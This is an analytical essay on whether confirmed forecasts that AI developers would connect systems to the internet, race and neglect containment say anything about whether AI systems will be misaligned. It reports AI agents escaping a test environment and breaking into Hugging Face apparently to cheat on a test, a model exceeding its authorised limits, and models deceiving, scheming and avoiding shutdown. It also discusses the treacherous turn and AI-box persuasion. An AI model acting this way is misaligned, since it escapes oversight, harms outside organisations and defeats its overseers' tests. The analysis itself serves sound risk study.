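# Whether confirmed forecasts about careless AI developers support claims that AI systems will be misaligned

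## The dispute and the ideas needed to judge it

Since the early 2000s, writers who warn that advanced artificial intelligence could end in disaster have predicted that developers would race one another, connect their AI systems to the world and put little effort into confining them. They have also predicted that an advanced AI would pursue goals nobody meant to give it. Developers have since done much of what these writers expected. People now disagree over whether that is any reason to believe the writers' predictions about the goals of AI systems.

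The usual example is connecting AI to the internet. Eliezer Yudkowsky, founder of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute and the best known of these writers, discussed it in a 2025 interview with the journalist Ezra Klein. He recalled people assuring him that developers could keep a superintelligence (an AI far more capable than any human) off the internet until they were very sure of it. "But in real life, what everybody does is immediately connect AI to the internet," he said, in a passage that Big Think reprinted. He added that profit is one reason companies then build AIs that work relentlessly on hard problems, since these earn more than easygoing ones.

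Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, his co-author on the 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, give a longer version on the book's website, under *Can developers just keep the AI in a box?* They write that fifteen years ago sceptics objected that nobody would be "dumb enough to give an AI much freedom of action". Today's laboratories let AIs run code, smaller firms give each new model every tool they can find, and Microsoft and Apple are pushing AI that sees a customer's email, photos and calendar. Yudkowsky told Klein that AI is already online while companies train it, but he and Soares write more carefully on the website that AIs get no internet access during training, although the computers training them are online. Anyone scoring the forecast has to decide which of these counts as "connected".

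Some people count the outcome in favour of AI safety arguments generally. On the Effective Altruism Forum, a user called freedomandutility (2024), in *What predictions from theoretical AI Safety research have been confirmed*, asked for examples because they might lead a sceptic to take the field's concerns more seriously. The highest-scoring answer, from a user called Larks, was "That people will choose to let the AI out of the box." Larks separately listed the claim that intelligent AIs will not automatically be moral, and so did not confuse the two. But a reader counting confirmed predictions for "AI safety" as a whole would put both towards the same total.

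### Three claims

That column combines three claims. The *institutional claim* is that AI developers will race, grant broad access and neglect containment. The *misalignment claim* is that advanced AI built with available methods will pursue goals its developers did not intend, in dangerous ways. The *catastrophe claim* is that misaligned AI will do irreversible harm on a very large scale. It depends on the misalignment claim and on further premises, for instance that the AI is capable of such harm and that nobody stops it in time.

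Suppose a family buys a large dog, and a neighbour predicts that they will leave the gate open and that the dog will bite. The family does leave the gate open. The neighbour was right about the family, but the dog may still be gentle. A careful family that keeps its gate shut can also own a dog that would bite the first child it met. A fatal attack would also require the dog to be strong, a person to be within reach, and nobody to be able to pull the dog off.

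The misalignment claim does not require AI systems to be malicious. In *Why Are We Talking About Superintelligence?*, a critical piece on the Klein interview, the computer scientist Cal Newport quotes Yudkowsky's comparison with builders who put up a skyscraper where an ant heap used to be. The builders are not trying to kill the ants. The misalignment claim also does not establish the catastrophe claim. *Misaligned AI is no longer just theory*, from the news site Transformer, reviewed tests in which models deceived people, schemed and avoided shutdown. It said this behaviour showed that misalignment was possible, but that it remained unclear whether harm would follow.

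Whether the misalignment claim is true depends partly on *alignment difficulty*, meaning how much skill, time and money it would take to give an AI system the intended goals, and partly on *alignment effort*, meaning how much of these developers put in. A family that leaves the gate open may also have skipped the training classes, so an open gate could be a weak sign of a dangerous dog. Separating the claim about carelessness from the claim about misalignment does not settle how far this applies to AI. People who agree on much else also disagree about the misalignment claim. In *AI researchers debate what we should do next*, a conversation hosted by the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel (2026), the AI researchers Daniel Kokotajlo and Ege Erdil agreed on a good deal but differed over how much it matters that current AIs mostly seem nice.

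### Containment, broad access and racing

*Containment*, or boxing, means restricting an AI system's access to networks, tools and people so that it cannot act freely. Yudkowsky and Soares point out in *If Anyone Builds It* that a developer could easily make an AI safe by burying its computers in a dozen metres of concrete and letting nobody near them, but the AI would then be useless.

Containing an AI becomes harder once it may talk to someone. Yudkowsky tested this in 2002 with a role-playing game, which The Spectator describes. A person played the AI over text chat and had two hours to persuade a human gatekeeper to release it. The gatekeepers knew that the "AI" was supposed to be dangerous, and it had nothing of value to offer them, yet at least two of them released it. A few volunteers in a game are weak evidence of how a company's staff would behave, but the game does show why telling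 people not to release an AI doesn't guarantee that it stays contained.

*Broad access* means connecting an AI system to the internet, software tools and large numbers of users. An assistant that reads its customers' mail and runs programs for them has a lot of it. *Racing* means developing or releasing AI faster, or with less caution, because competitors might get there first. The Nation's *Time Has Run Out for AI Risk Deniers* quotes Jacob Coxon, a researcher who resigned from Anthropic in 2026, accusing that company and his previous employer, OpenAI, of "racing straight to self-improving superintelligence". Yudkowsky and Soares link racing and access through incentives: access makes an AI more profitable, and a company that held back would leave the future to a more reckless one.

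### How much credit a correct forecast earns

A *base rate* is how often an outcome occurs in a class of comparable past cases. Suppose that in a desert town the sun shines on 96 days in 100 and snow falls on one day in 1,000. A newcomer who claims to have a method for predicting the next day's weather forecasts sun, and the sun shines. This is only weak evidence for her method, because anyone who forecast sun every day would be right 96 times in 100. If she forecast snow and it snowed, that would be much stronger evidence, because a guess of snow would be right only once in 1,000 times.

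The *likelihood ratio* measures the difference. It is the probability of the evidence if a claim is true, divided by its probability if the claim is false. To use it, multiply the odds on the claim by the ratio:

odds after the evidence = odds before the evidence × likelihood ratio

Here the claim is that her method works. Suppose that if it works, she is right 99% of the time when she forecasts sun and 90% of the time when she forecasts snow, and that if it doesn't, she is right only as often as the base rate. The ratio for a correct forecast of sun is then 0.99 / 0.96, or about 1.03, and for a correct forecast of snow it is 0.90 / 0.001, or 900. A resident who heard her forecast and put the odds that her method works at 1 to 100 would barely change them after a correct forecast of sun. After a correct forecast of snow, the resident should raise them to 900 to 100, or 9 to 1 in her favour.

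This limits how much a successful but unsurprising forecast can support a claim. If an outcome had a 96% chance of happening even if the claim were false, observing it can multiply the odds that the claim is true by at most 1 / 0.96, or about 1.04.

A likelihood ratio also applies to only one claim at a time. Suppose the newcomer has said that there is gold under the dunes. Snow is just as likely with gold there as without it, so the ratio for the gold claim is 1 and the snow doesn't change the odds of gold, however surprising it was. Residents might still reason that someone who was right about snow deserves a hearing about gold. That argument relies on her track record and has to be examined separately, for example by checking whether she knows geology.

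There is no long record of AI developers' behavior that shows how often to expect carelessness, so someone has to choose comparable cases, such as consumer software or nuclear laboratories. That choice strongly affects how surprising the developers' carelessness looks.

### The critics' case

The full case against counting these forecasts as support for the misalignment claim is a reconstruction from arguments made by different people. Most of them had a recent incident in mind rather than the old forecasts. In July 2026, OpenAI agents undergoing a cybersecurity test escaped their test environment and broke into Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and benchmarks.

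The critics blame the failures on institutions. Jerry Kaplan, an entrepreneur who lectures at Stanford, told the writer Yascha Mounk in *Jerry Kaplan on Why AI Won’t Kill Us All* that the break-in was "a total failure of the test environment", and spoke of incompetence and negligence. He compared AI systems to a toy whose maker never considered that a child might choke on it. The journalist Eoin Higgins (2026), in *Hugging Face and the pitfalls of AI narratives*, similarly concluded that OpenAI had not properly restricted the agents, and blamed the panic on commentators who uncritically accepted the industry's claims about how powerful its products are. Neither was assessing forecasts from the 2000s. But if they are right about the incident, the forecast it confirms is the one about companies.

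The critics' next point, which none of those named here makes explicitly, is that the outcome was nearly certain. The best support for it comes from Yudkowsky and Soares, who explain broad access by profit. Anyone who knew that companies want revenue could have made the same forecast without a theory of AI goals, which would make it an easy forecast to get right.

The claim that AI developers will be careless is logically separate from the claim that AI systems will be misaligned. In *OpenAI’s disconcerting hack of HuggingFace*, the cognitive scientist Gary Marcus called the hack a wake-up call and wanted AI development to slow down. But he thought the system was trying to cheat on a test, and had not built a goal for itself or developed a motive. If developers would connect a well-behaved AI to the internet as readily as a badly behaved one, their doing so has a likelihood ratio of 1 for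 the misalignment claim, which means it isn't evidence for or against it.

Marcus and Kaplan both deny that the AI had goals of its own making, but the misalignment claim requires only goals that the developers did not intend. An agent that breaks into another company to get a better test score might have such a goal without having invented it. So their reading of the incident does not rule out misalignment, though it may seem to.

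### The defenders' replies

The defenders' case is also pieced together. One reply is that the argument for danger was always a *conjunctive argument*, meaning that its conclusion needs several premises to be true together. Evidence for any one premise supports the conclusion, even if it doesn't support the other premises. For example, a parent on the street who was relying on the gate has reason to worry more after finding it open, even though the parent has learned nothing about the dog.

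Recent warnings often combine a concern about AI systems with one about their developers. Paul Christiano, who heads the Alignment Research Center, argues that developers should pause algorithmic progress until they can secure their models and research secrets. As Patel (2026) summarizes the argument in *Paul Christiano*, if China could steal the technology, the laboratories could no longer slow down even if they saw their models "going off the rails". This danger requires both a misbehaving model and a developer unable to stop. The Nation similarly quotes Ajeya Cotra, one of the researchers who investigated the Hugging Face break-in, as fearing that future rogue agents might cover their tracks better and that AI companies might paper over the problem.

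This reply fits Yudkowsky and Soares less well. If Anyone Builds It gives two answers to whether developers can keep an AI boxed: "They won't" and "It wouldn't work if they did." This is a *disjunctive argument*, in which any one of several reasons is enough to establish the conclusion. For the second answer, they imagine an AI that may talk only to a woman called Alice, who is to build the technology it designs. Alice would have to carry out steps she doesn't understand, so the AI could act through her. If this is right, an unaligned AI is dangerous even when developers are careful, and their case never depended on carelessness. The confirmed forecast should matter most to people who took misalignment seriously but expected boxing to work.

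The other reply is that the institutional claim was contested at the time. If informed people expected developers to use boxes, the forecast was more surprising than safe. So far, the evidence that they expected this comes from people whom the outcome favours, who recall objections from sceptics they do not name. Documents from the time would be much better evidence. Even if they fully confirmed these recollections, a surprising success for the institutional claim would not change the likelihood ratio for the misalignment claim unless something connects the two claims.

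### What has to be settled, in order

Each of these questions depends to some extent on the answers before it.

1. What exactly did the early writers forecast, and have developers done that, or only something like it?
2. How likely did the outcome look to informed people beforehand?
3. Which of the three claims does the outcome support, and how strongly?
4. Are careless developers more likely to build misaligned systems? If so, the likelihood ratio for the misalignment claim is above 1 after all.
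5. How much should success in forecasting companies add to the same writers' credibility about AI goals, once their mistakes are on the table as well?
6. Which parts of the 2026 incidents are evidence about developers, and which are evidence about the models?

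## Checking what was forecast against what developers did

Most people who cite the old forecasts do so from memory, and the original texts vary more than people remember. Some writers predicted what developers would do. Others only warned of what developers might do, and a warning can be sensible even if what it warns of never happens. Still others argued that a box built to contain an AI would fail, which doesn't predict whether developers would build one.

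### Arguments that a box would fail

In some of the oldest discussions, writers assumed that somebody would build a secure container for AI. In December 1998 Brian Atkins asked a mailing list whether anyone could securely contain a superintelligent AI. Billy Brown (1998) answered that it wasn't feasible. He said nobody had managed it even for programs that humans write, and he couldn't think of an operating system that had never had a serious security problem. He added that a superintelligence would need much faster machines running much more complex programs. Atkins (1998) replied with the example of a large corporation that builds its own AI to take down its rivals. It keeps the AI in a secure facility "totally cut off from the Internet", with very strict procedures for the people who deal with it. He asked whether that shouldn't be enough to contain it.

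The two men disagreed about how strong the containment would be. Atkins did imagine a company trying to beat its competitors, but in his example the competition leads to a sealed facility rather than broad access.

Yudkowsky (2002) was less sure that developers would start with a box. Colin Hales, another member of a mailing list, had remarked that an AI able to argue its way past its jailer would never have been confined. Yudkowsky mostly agreed, but he expected people to keep proposing larger boxes, such as a sealed laboratory, or to suggest training the AI with outside exposure and confining it afterwards. His role-playing game was meant to show that humans cannot keep the AI in, which he thought would make all of this moot. The game tested whether containment would work, so its result is not evidence about whether developers would try it.

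Yudkowsky and Soares's account of the debate in If Anyone Builds It fits this. They used to answer sceptics with the argument about the AI buried in concrete, whereas today's answer begins with "They won't". The older answer does contain a prediction about developers' conduct, because it assumes they will want their AI to do something useful. Still, much of what people now remember as a forecast of carelessness was an argument that care would not be enough.

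### Forecasts that developers would let it out

Two messages sent to one mailing-list thread on 2 October 2000 come closer to predicting conduct. In one, Dan Fabulich (2000) answered a correspondent who thought a controlled deployment was possible. Most of his reply argues that an AI markedly smarter than its keepers would probably persuade them, or a more easily manipulated public, to release it. He added that, politically, he found it hard to imagine a liberal democracy keeping an AI locked up for good while it begged for a little monitored access. "Just a web browser!" he wrote, in the voice of somebody giving way. An AI allowed to communicate with nobody, he said, would be no more use to its owners than a giant space heater.

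Fabulich was right about the browser. His explanation was that the AI would plead for it, though, and developers needed no pleading.

The programmer Hal Finney (2000) made a forecast that was closer to what happened. He was replying to Atkins, who by then doubted that any "Turing Police" would track down and contain AIs within the next twenty years. Finney expected progress to be slow and incremental, with companies putting each improved AI "to work immediately because of the many commercial opportunities". His forecast included no stage at which developers would confine an AI. Because companies would put each AI to use, he expected the public to know the state of the art and to be arguing about the ethical and practical dilemmas long before anyone built a superhuman AI.

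But Finney drew a fairly comforting conclusion from it. He thought superintelligence would not catch society by surprise, and that a society more worried about the dangers than the opportunities might well restrict AI research. It seems a person could predict early commercial release quite accurately without seeing it as a step towards disaster.

Carl Feynman's message of 15 June 2001 to SL4, a mailing list for discussing superintelligence, is the fullest account of how pressure to release an AI might build. He was replying to Jimmy Wales, the co-founder of Wikipedia, who had imagined threatening a boxed AI with a gun. Feynman granted that keeping the AI in would be easy if nobody ever meant to let it out. But he said an effective jail also needs some way of deciding whether to release the AI, and he told a story about how that decision might go.

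In Feynman's scenario, people visit the AI one at a time. One gets stock tips that make him a billionaire, and another gets advice that saves her marriage. Others get a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, spiritual insights that start a mass movement, and the formula for a pill that cures schizophrenia. The AI seems very nice throughout and never asks for its freedom, but the visitors ask on its behalf. The billionaire offers five billion dollars if the AI may run a mutual fund, the wife wants it to counsel other couples by telephone, and the pharmacologist wants it to have a brain scanner and a chemistry lab. The guru's followers plan a vigil on the lawn. Feynman asked whether, if the guard turns them all away, the board of directors will too, and whether the system administrator who walked off with a backup tape will.

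Feynman presented this as a story about how an AI *could* get out, so a strict scorer might count it only as a possibility. But he concluded more firmly that no jail would hold a superintelligence for long if people outside really wanted to talk to it. I would count that as a forecast of how people would behave if someone had built the jail.

He also separated the institutional claim from the misalignment claim. He wrote that the AI, once free, would have billions of dollars and thousands of trusting friends, and that this would be fine as long as it stayed nice.

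The most general forecast comes from *Why Tool AIs Want to Be Agent AIs* (Gwern, 2016), which responds to a proposal Holden Karnofsky made in 2011, when he was at the charity evaluator GiveWell. Karnofsky expected advanced AI to be a tool like Google Maps, which calculates a good route and displays it, whereas an agent calculates the best action and carries it out. If developers built only tools, people would make every decision to act, which would be a way of containing the AI.

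One of Gwern's two reasons for expecting agents to displace tools was speed. Suppose a machine takes a minute to reach a decision and a person takes another minute to approve it. If the machine becomes ten times faster, the total falls only from two minutes to 1.1, and the person accounts for about 91% of it. Removing the person would then make the process eleven times faster. The better the AI gets, the more its owner gains by removing the person, and a competitor who does so first has an advantage. Gwern's examples include high-frequency trading and military drones.

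The other reason is that agents give better answers. An agent can choose to only communicate, so it should be able to answer as well as a tool, given enough data to learn when not to act. It can also choose which data to learn from, or look things up with outside software or the internet. Companies would therefore want to connect even an AI whose only job was to answer questions.

This is a forecast of conduct, though Gwern hedged it by saying that regulation and fear of very bad outcomes might slow or even stop the adoption of agents, "but the pressure will always be there". Gwern has revised the essay since 2016, and it now discusses GPT-3, a language model from 2020, so not everything in it was forecast in 2016.

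### Warnings about confident developers

*Artificial Intelligence as a Positive and Negative Factor in Global Risk*, Yudkowsky's best-known early paper, discusses access much less than its reputation might suggest. He circulated a draft (Yudkowsky, 2006) before Oxford University Press published it as a chapter in 2008. He wrote that the greatest danger is that people conclude too early that they understand AI. He describes one path to catastrophe in which researchers accumulate algorithms that happen to work until they have an intelligent program, and believe it will be friendly without deeply understanding how it operates. This warning is about what developers believe, rather than what they connect their systems to.

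In the chapter, he also said that sharp jumps in intelligence were likely enough to be the dominant possibility, and his strategy was to make sure that the first AI to cross the threshold was friendly. That scenario largely excludes years of consumer products that improve gradually.

People often cite a passage in Nick Bostrom's *Superintelligence* (2014) as a prediction that developers would release AI carelessly. In the passage, excerpted in *Nick Bostrom on the Dangers of Superintelligent Machines*, AI first spreads through cars, factories and weapons, with occasional fatal accidents. The accidents become rarer as the machines improve, so people conclude that smarter AI is safer. A research group then tests a much more general AI in a sandbox (a closed test environment), where it behaves better as it grows more intelligent.

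By this time, several things make it hard to keep objecting. Earlier alarmists were repeatedly wrong, the safety trend is favourable, the sandbox results are excellent, large industries have money at stake, and researchers will not abandon decades of work just as it is about to succeed. So the researchers let the AI out, and it turns on them. Bostrom calls this the "treacherous turn": an AI cooperates while it is weak and strikes once it is strong enough.

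In Bostrom's scenario, the researchers test the AI carefully and release it because the results are good, so they are not careless. He described how this *could* happen to warn that sensible precautions might give the wrong answer. The release of an AI after good test results matches only half of the scenario. The other half is that the good behaviour was misleading, and we can't tell that from the release alone.

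### A future that nobody quite described

After ChatGPT made AI famous, one participant in these debates thought that forecasters had missed a foreseeable scenario. In this scenario, companies gradually improve helpful AI tools, sell them for profit and connect them to the internet. People discuss how the systems will eventually become dangerous, and safety-minded groups set up tests. But nobody creates a political or regulatory mechanism to force a slowdown when a system fails a test, so companies keep releasing by default. The writer knew of no one who had highlighted such a future, and thought the old debate over whether an AI could escape its box had perhaps become irrelevant.

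The complaint is partly right. In 2000, Finney predicted the gradual progress, the commercial release and the public discussion. Kaj Sotala and Roman Yampolskiy predicted more in their 2015 survey, *Responses to Catastrophic AGI Risk*. They argued that firms would keep replacing workers with more capable AI because it was cheaper, and that owners would be tempted to turn even an AI that only answered questions into one that acted. They thought competition in fields such as finance and warfare might leave people little choice but to hand over more control. They also reported an argument that speculative long-term risks were unlikely to persuade governments to regulate a technology so profitable and so hard to define.

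Predictions that developers would test their AI are hard to find in the early texts. Karnofsky's blog, Cold Takes, describes a scenario in which companies test their AI because they need some level of safety to sell it. The tests fall short because safety is hard to measure and the incentive to race is strong. But Karnofsky wrote this in the 2020s, when companies were already selling language models, so it can't count as an early forecast.

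The early writers left out a detail about what happens when a developer has been careful enough to find a problem. The omission matters, though it would be unfair to mark them wrong for it. A forecaster who expects developers not to look for problems would make the same prediction about ChatGPT as one who expects them to find problems and carry on, but the two would disagree about what a company does after a bad test result.

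### The record of access and racing

An outside user took one of the first steps. A commenter recalls in *AGI isn't just a technology* that in June 2020 this user needed only weeks to connect OpenAI's API, which lets other programmers run its models, to a command line and try to make the model act on its own. Google's language model LaMDA got access to the live internet soon afterwards, and start-ups such as Adept set out to turn language models into agents.

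Then, in 2023, OpenAI added plugins to ChatGPT, which linked the model to outside services. The commenter describes hundreds of them, along with a system that let ChatGPT write and run code, browse web pages and place telephone calls. The commenter thought all this had gone as predicted, which seems fair on the question of access. The 2020 episode also shows a weakness in any forecast that mentions only developers, since a company that sells access to its model has handed part of the decision to its customers.

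Developers then built agents, which Shahidi, Rusak and colleagues define as autonomous software that pursues goals on somebody's behalf. The economists expect agents to use the internet, communicate with people and other agents, and send and receive money. They note that a variety of agents are already available. In *Aren't AIs just tools?*, part of *If Anyone Builds It*, Yudkowsky and Soares give the same commercial explanation for agents as for broad access, and add that users want agents. Gwern had already made a very similar argument.

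Companies tried to limit what the connected systems could do, often without much success. *If Anyone Builds It* cites researchers who in 2024 examined eleven software frameworks that link language models to other programs and found twenty vulnerabilities, nineteen of which let an attacker run code remotely. This supports the part of the institutional claim about neglect of containment, although security flaws are common in all kinds of software.

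The clearest single piece of evidence of racing is that Anthropic dropped a pledge to pause development if it lacked adequate safeguards. The pledge was part of the Responsible Scaling Policy, the company's own set of safety rules, until a new version removed it in February 2026. Semafor reported in *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* (2026) that the company would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor. This is racing because the company's caution depends on its competitors' position.

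### The record of restraint

Later that year, both companies did stop some of their work. In August 2026, OpenAI announced that for two weeks it had paused the reinforcement learning (training by reward) that prepares its latest models for release, Axios reported in *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026). Anthropic said in *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) that it had halted outside cybersecurity evaluations and paused its riskier training environments for several weeks.

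OpenAI went further in September. It said it would pause all other training, evaluation and tool use for its most capable models, and resume training only when it was confident it had additional safeguards, according to the Associated Press in *OpenAI Pauses Training of Latest Models After Agents Probed Government Sites...* (2026).

OpenAI also held back products. It judged that its flagship model, GPT-6 Astra, had crossed the "Critical" threshold for cybersecurity in its own safety framework. It still released the model, but gave only a small group of testers access to the full cyber capabilities (Axios, *OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber tools*, 2026). It then shelved the planned October release of the successor, GPT-6.1 Astra, which in internal tests had not reliably stayed within what it was authorised to do (Reuters, *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety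 tests, WSJ reports*, 2026).

These episodes count against the institutional claim if it means that developers never hold back. They count less against a milder version, in which developers grant access by default and restrain themselves after something has gone wrong. The August pauses were short and came after AI agents had broken into other organisations' systems. The shelving of GPT-6.1 Astra is the stronger counterexample, because the developer stopped the release in response to an internal test, before the public had the product.

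The table sets the early claims beside this record.

| Claim | Date | Outcome | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| Finney: companies will put improved AI to work at once for commercial reasons | 2000 | ChatGPT plugins in 2023; agents with tools in 2025 and 2026 | Correct |
| Fabulich: people will give in to an AI that begs for a web browser | 2000 | ChatGPT plugins in 2023 included browsing, and no AI had to beg | Right about access, wrong about the cause |
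| Feynman: satisfied users will press for the release of a well-behaved AI | 2001 | Developers connected AI to the internet because it was useful and profitable; there was no jail to open | Right about the pressure, wrong about the starting point |
| Yudkowsky: developers may wrongly believe that their AI is friendly | 2006, published 2008 | Broad access since 2020 | A warning that access alone does not test |
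| Bostrom: good sandbox results may lead developers to release a dangerous AI | 2014 | OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra with limits on its cyber features and shelved GPT-6.1 Astra after poor test results | A warning, not borne out so far |
| Sotala and Yampolskiy: competition may leave people little choice but to give AI more control | 2015 | Anthropic dropped its pause pledge in February 2026; it and OpenAI paused some training later that year | Partly correct |
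| Gwern: users and markets will prefer agents to tools | 2016 | Agents with tools in 2025 and 2026 | Correct |

The forecasts that did best are the ones about commercial incentives. They are also the least specific about danger.

### Whether connecting a weak system counts

Several of these verdicts face a serious objection. Feynman, Fabulich and Bostrom were writing about AI that could outwit the people in charge of it, but developers first connected systems that they judged too weak to do much harm. It would be odd to count this as confirming the forecasts, though it may be a reason to watch what developers do as their systems become more capable.

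People were already arguing about this when OpenAI trained an early model to browse the web. One critic was appalled that the company had given an AI internet access during training, in a way people knew was exploitable. The critic thought the first rule was not to give an AI access to the internet, and that OpenAI wasn't even pretending to take precautions.

Another participant agreed that connecting a truly general AI during training could be a fatal mistake, but thought there had to be a line somewhere. OpenAI had explicitly considered the risk and decided that its model was on the safe side of that line, though one could disagree with where the company drew it. Taken literally, the criticism would require anyone working on AI to unplug the computer, whatever program it was running.

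The second participant seems to me to have the better of this exchange as far as that particular model goes. 

Putting a system online does not by itself show that a company neglected containment, since the company may have weighed the risk and accepted it. But the same participant offered the critic a better argument, based on the winner's curse. Suppose that five laboratories estimate the risk of an experiment at 1%, 3%, 5%, 7% and 9%, that the true figure is 5%, and that each will go ahead if its own estimate is below 2%. The estimates are right on average, but the laboratory that most underestimates the risk still runs the experiment. A developer's sincere judgment that its system is weak is therefore less reassuring when that developer has chosen to proceed.

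Suppose one company would disconnect any AI it believed to be dangerous, and another would never disconnect a profitable one. Both put a weak chatbot online, so seeing the chatbot online gives a likelihood ratio of about 1 between them. The companies behave differently only once they believe a system is dangerous. If the cautious company would leave such a system fully connected one time in ten and the reckless company nine times in ten, finding it fully connected gives a ratio of 9 in favour of recklessness.

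Whether ChatGPT plugins confirm a forecast depends on what the forecaster claimed. Finney and Gwern described a process that begins with weak systems, so the plugins clearly confirm their forecasts. Yudkowsky warned of developers who are wrong about their own AI, and confirming that would require evidence that a system they thought was safe was actually unsafe. If a forecaster predicted that developers would release an AI they had reason to fear, the plugins are at most an early sign of it.

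Developers' habit of connecting weak AI systems to the internet is still some evidence of how they will treat stronger ones. Systems improve gradually, so there is no obvious point at which a company must start isolating them. By the time a system is strong, the company has customers who depend on the connection and competitors who will keep theirs. A defender of the forecasts can reasonably say that this habit was always the most likely way for a dangerous AI to end up online, but the habit doesn't prove that developers will keep to it when they are frightened.

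A critic also cannot keep excusing each new release on the ground that the system is still weak, because developers' published thresholds give both sides a standard that neither chose after the event. GPT-6 Astra crossed OpenAI's cybersecurity threshold, and the company neither withheld the model nor released it in full, which does not fit either of the two imaginary companies very well. With GPT-6.1 Astra, OpenAI acted like the cautious one. These are two decisions by one company, about systems well short of the superintelligence in Feynman's jail.

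## Estimating how likely the behaviour looked beforehand

Whether OpenAI's treatment of its two Astra models looks reckless or restrained depends on what one expected of a technology company, and so does how much credit the forecasters deserve. If almost anyone could have predicted in 2005 that AI developers would put their systems online and hurry to release them, the forecasters deserve little credit for predicting it.

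Hardly anyone estimated beforehand how likely AI developers were to be careless. The philosopher Joseph Carlsmith and his reviewers gave probabilities for a related premise about incentives, but not until the 2020s. An estimate for earlier years has to be based on how the makers of other technologies behaved and on what people wrote about AI at the time.

### What commerce had done before

A critic who thinks the outcome was nearly certain can point to industries in which companies cut corners on safety to keep up with rivals. In a 2025 essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute, the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor call such races to the bottom "historically extremely common". Their examples include garment factories, meatpacking, steamboats, mining and early aviation. Companies in these industries kept whatever they saved on safety, while workers or customers suffered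 much of the harm from accidents. Customers couldn't easily judge how safe a product was, so a careful company had trouble charging more for its care.

Narayanan and Kapoor's views are useful evidence because they have no stake in the old forecasts. They regard catastrophic misalignment as a speculative risk, and they think regulation usually ends races between companies by making them pay for the harm they do. They also mention failures in AI products that look obvious afterwards. Microsoft's Bing chatbot behaved erratically in long conversations, evidently because its developers had not expected anyone to talk to it for more than a few turns. So someone can be fairly unworried about the goals of AI systems and still expect their makers to be careless.

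Connecting industrial control systems to the internet is a closer parallel to connecting AI. These systems are the computers that run power stations, waterworks and factory lines, and their owners have good reason to keep strangers out. Owners and vendors used to answer warnings about security holes by saying that the systems were not online. Éireann Leverett, then a student at Cambridge, checked this for a 2011 thesis. Using Shodan, a search engine that lists devices rather than web pages, he found 10,358 of the systems on the public internet, and only 17% required authorisation to connect.

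Here, too, people had given assurances that nobody would connect these systems, but some owners did. Leverett's count isn't a base rate, though, because it leaves out the systems he could not find. His figure would mean that owners connected about half of such systems if there were 20,000 in the world, but only about one in 200 if there were two million.

People who ran ordinary computer systems knew how these connections come about. Karnofsky (2012) repeated his proposal for tool AI in *Thoughts on the Singularity Institute (SI)*, a long critique of Yudkowsky's institute under its name at the time. In the comments, a system administrator described writing programs that answered a question and, once they did so reliably, giving them the power to act with as little human input as possible. The administrator called going from question-answerer to tool to agent "a natural progression", but had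 learned only through many errors how to stop such programs from making a mess, and still got surprises.

This is a good prediction of how developers would come to build agents, and it doesn't assume greed or depend on a theory of AI. However, the same administrator could not imagine wanting a program that improved itself, and would rather install improvements one at a time. Ordinary working practice made it easy to foresee that developers would give agents access, but it didn't lead the administrator to expect everything AI companies have since tried to do.

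Writers outside the AI safety literature also predicted racing early. Vernor Vinge, a mathematician and science-fiction writer, argued in a 1993 essay that each advance in automation brings such a large competitive advantage that a law against it merely ensures that somebody else gets it first. Economists who looked for races between companies found mixed evidence. Iain Cockburn and Rebecca Henderson (1994) examined research spending at ten large pharmaceutical companies, where the prize for being first is a patent. If the companies were racing, each one's spending should have responded strongly to its rivals' spending, but it responded only weakly. Josh Lerner (1997) found something more like a race among makers of disk drives, where the companies trailing the leader were the most likely to innovate.

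Neither of these studies measured caution. A company may hurry and still test its product, as drug companies are required to do. The patent-race research is therefore relevant to whether AI developers were likely to speed up in response to one another, but much less relevant to whether they would neglect containment while doing so.

The space shuttle Challenger is the usual example of neglect by people who know that their technology can kill. It broke apart in January 1986, killing all seven crew, after cold weather stiffened the rubber O-rings that sealed the joints of its booster rockets. In *The Challenger Launch Decision* (1996), the sociologist Diane Vaughan investigated whether managers had knowingly broken safety rules to keep to the schedule, and concluded that they had not. Engineers had found O-ring damage on earlier flights, analysed it, and judged it acceptable. Each safe return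 made the damage seem more normal, and engineers started their next judgment from that new baseline. Vaughan called this the "normalization of deviance". Engineers at the company that made the boosters objected to launching in the cold, but 24 previous safe returns weighed against their objection.

If Vaughan is right, an organisation full of careful people, with formal reviews at every stage, can still do something reckless, so carelessness at AI companies is more likely than one would think from reading their safety policies. But this is a single case, and sociologists study it because the shuttle exploded. Launches that engineers postponed until the weather improved don't become the subject of famous books.

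### What cautious people had done before

The argument for the opposite view begins with biology. In July 1974, Paul Berg and ten other scientists asked laboratories around the world to put off certain experiments with recombinant DNA, which combines genetic material from different organisms. They feared that an altered bacterium might escape and spread disease, though nobody had yet been harmed. Researchers generally kept to the moratorium until February 1975, when about 150 people met at Asilomar in California and agreed to resume most of the work under rules that required stricter containment for experiments judged more dangerous.

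The makers of this new technology called it dangerous, paused their work before any accident had happened, and built containment for it. A sceptic in 2000 who expected AI researchers to do the same had a reasonable precedent. But the case differed from AI in important ways. The moratorium lasted about seven months, most of the scientists depended on public funders who could enforce the rules, and hardly anyone was selling a product yet.

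Editing the human germline, which changes genes that a child will pass on, is a longer-lasting example. Françoise Baylis and colleagues (2020) surveyed policies in 106 countries. Of the 96 countries with relevant documents, 75 prohibited using an edited embryo to start a pregnancy, five of them with exceptions, and none explicitly permitted it. Despite such limits, the Chinese scientist He Jiankui announced in 2018 that twins had been born from embryos he had edited, but a Chinese court sent him to prison and other scientists did not rush to compete with him. One person breaking a rule is not the same as a whole field ignoring it, although one person can be enough to cause a catastrophe if the technology is dangerous enough.

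There are also examples from commercial technologies. According to Narayanan and Kapoor's Knight First Amendment Institute essay, self-driving cars took more than two decades to improve, partly because safety limited how fast companies could expand tests on real roads. Waymo, which deployed cautiously, did better commercially than Cruise, which was more aggressive and lost its licence. The essay also contrasts nuclear weapons, which countries raced to build, with nuclear power, where people living near the plants bore the risk and a backlash held the industry back. Narayanan and Kapoor had collected about 50 uses of software that makes decisions about individuals by predicting their behaviour, and found that most still relied on simple, decades-old statistical methods. They think safety is a major reason. Their medical evidence is less reassuring, because hospitals used one company's sepsis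 detection tool that missed two-thirds of cases.

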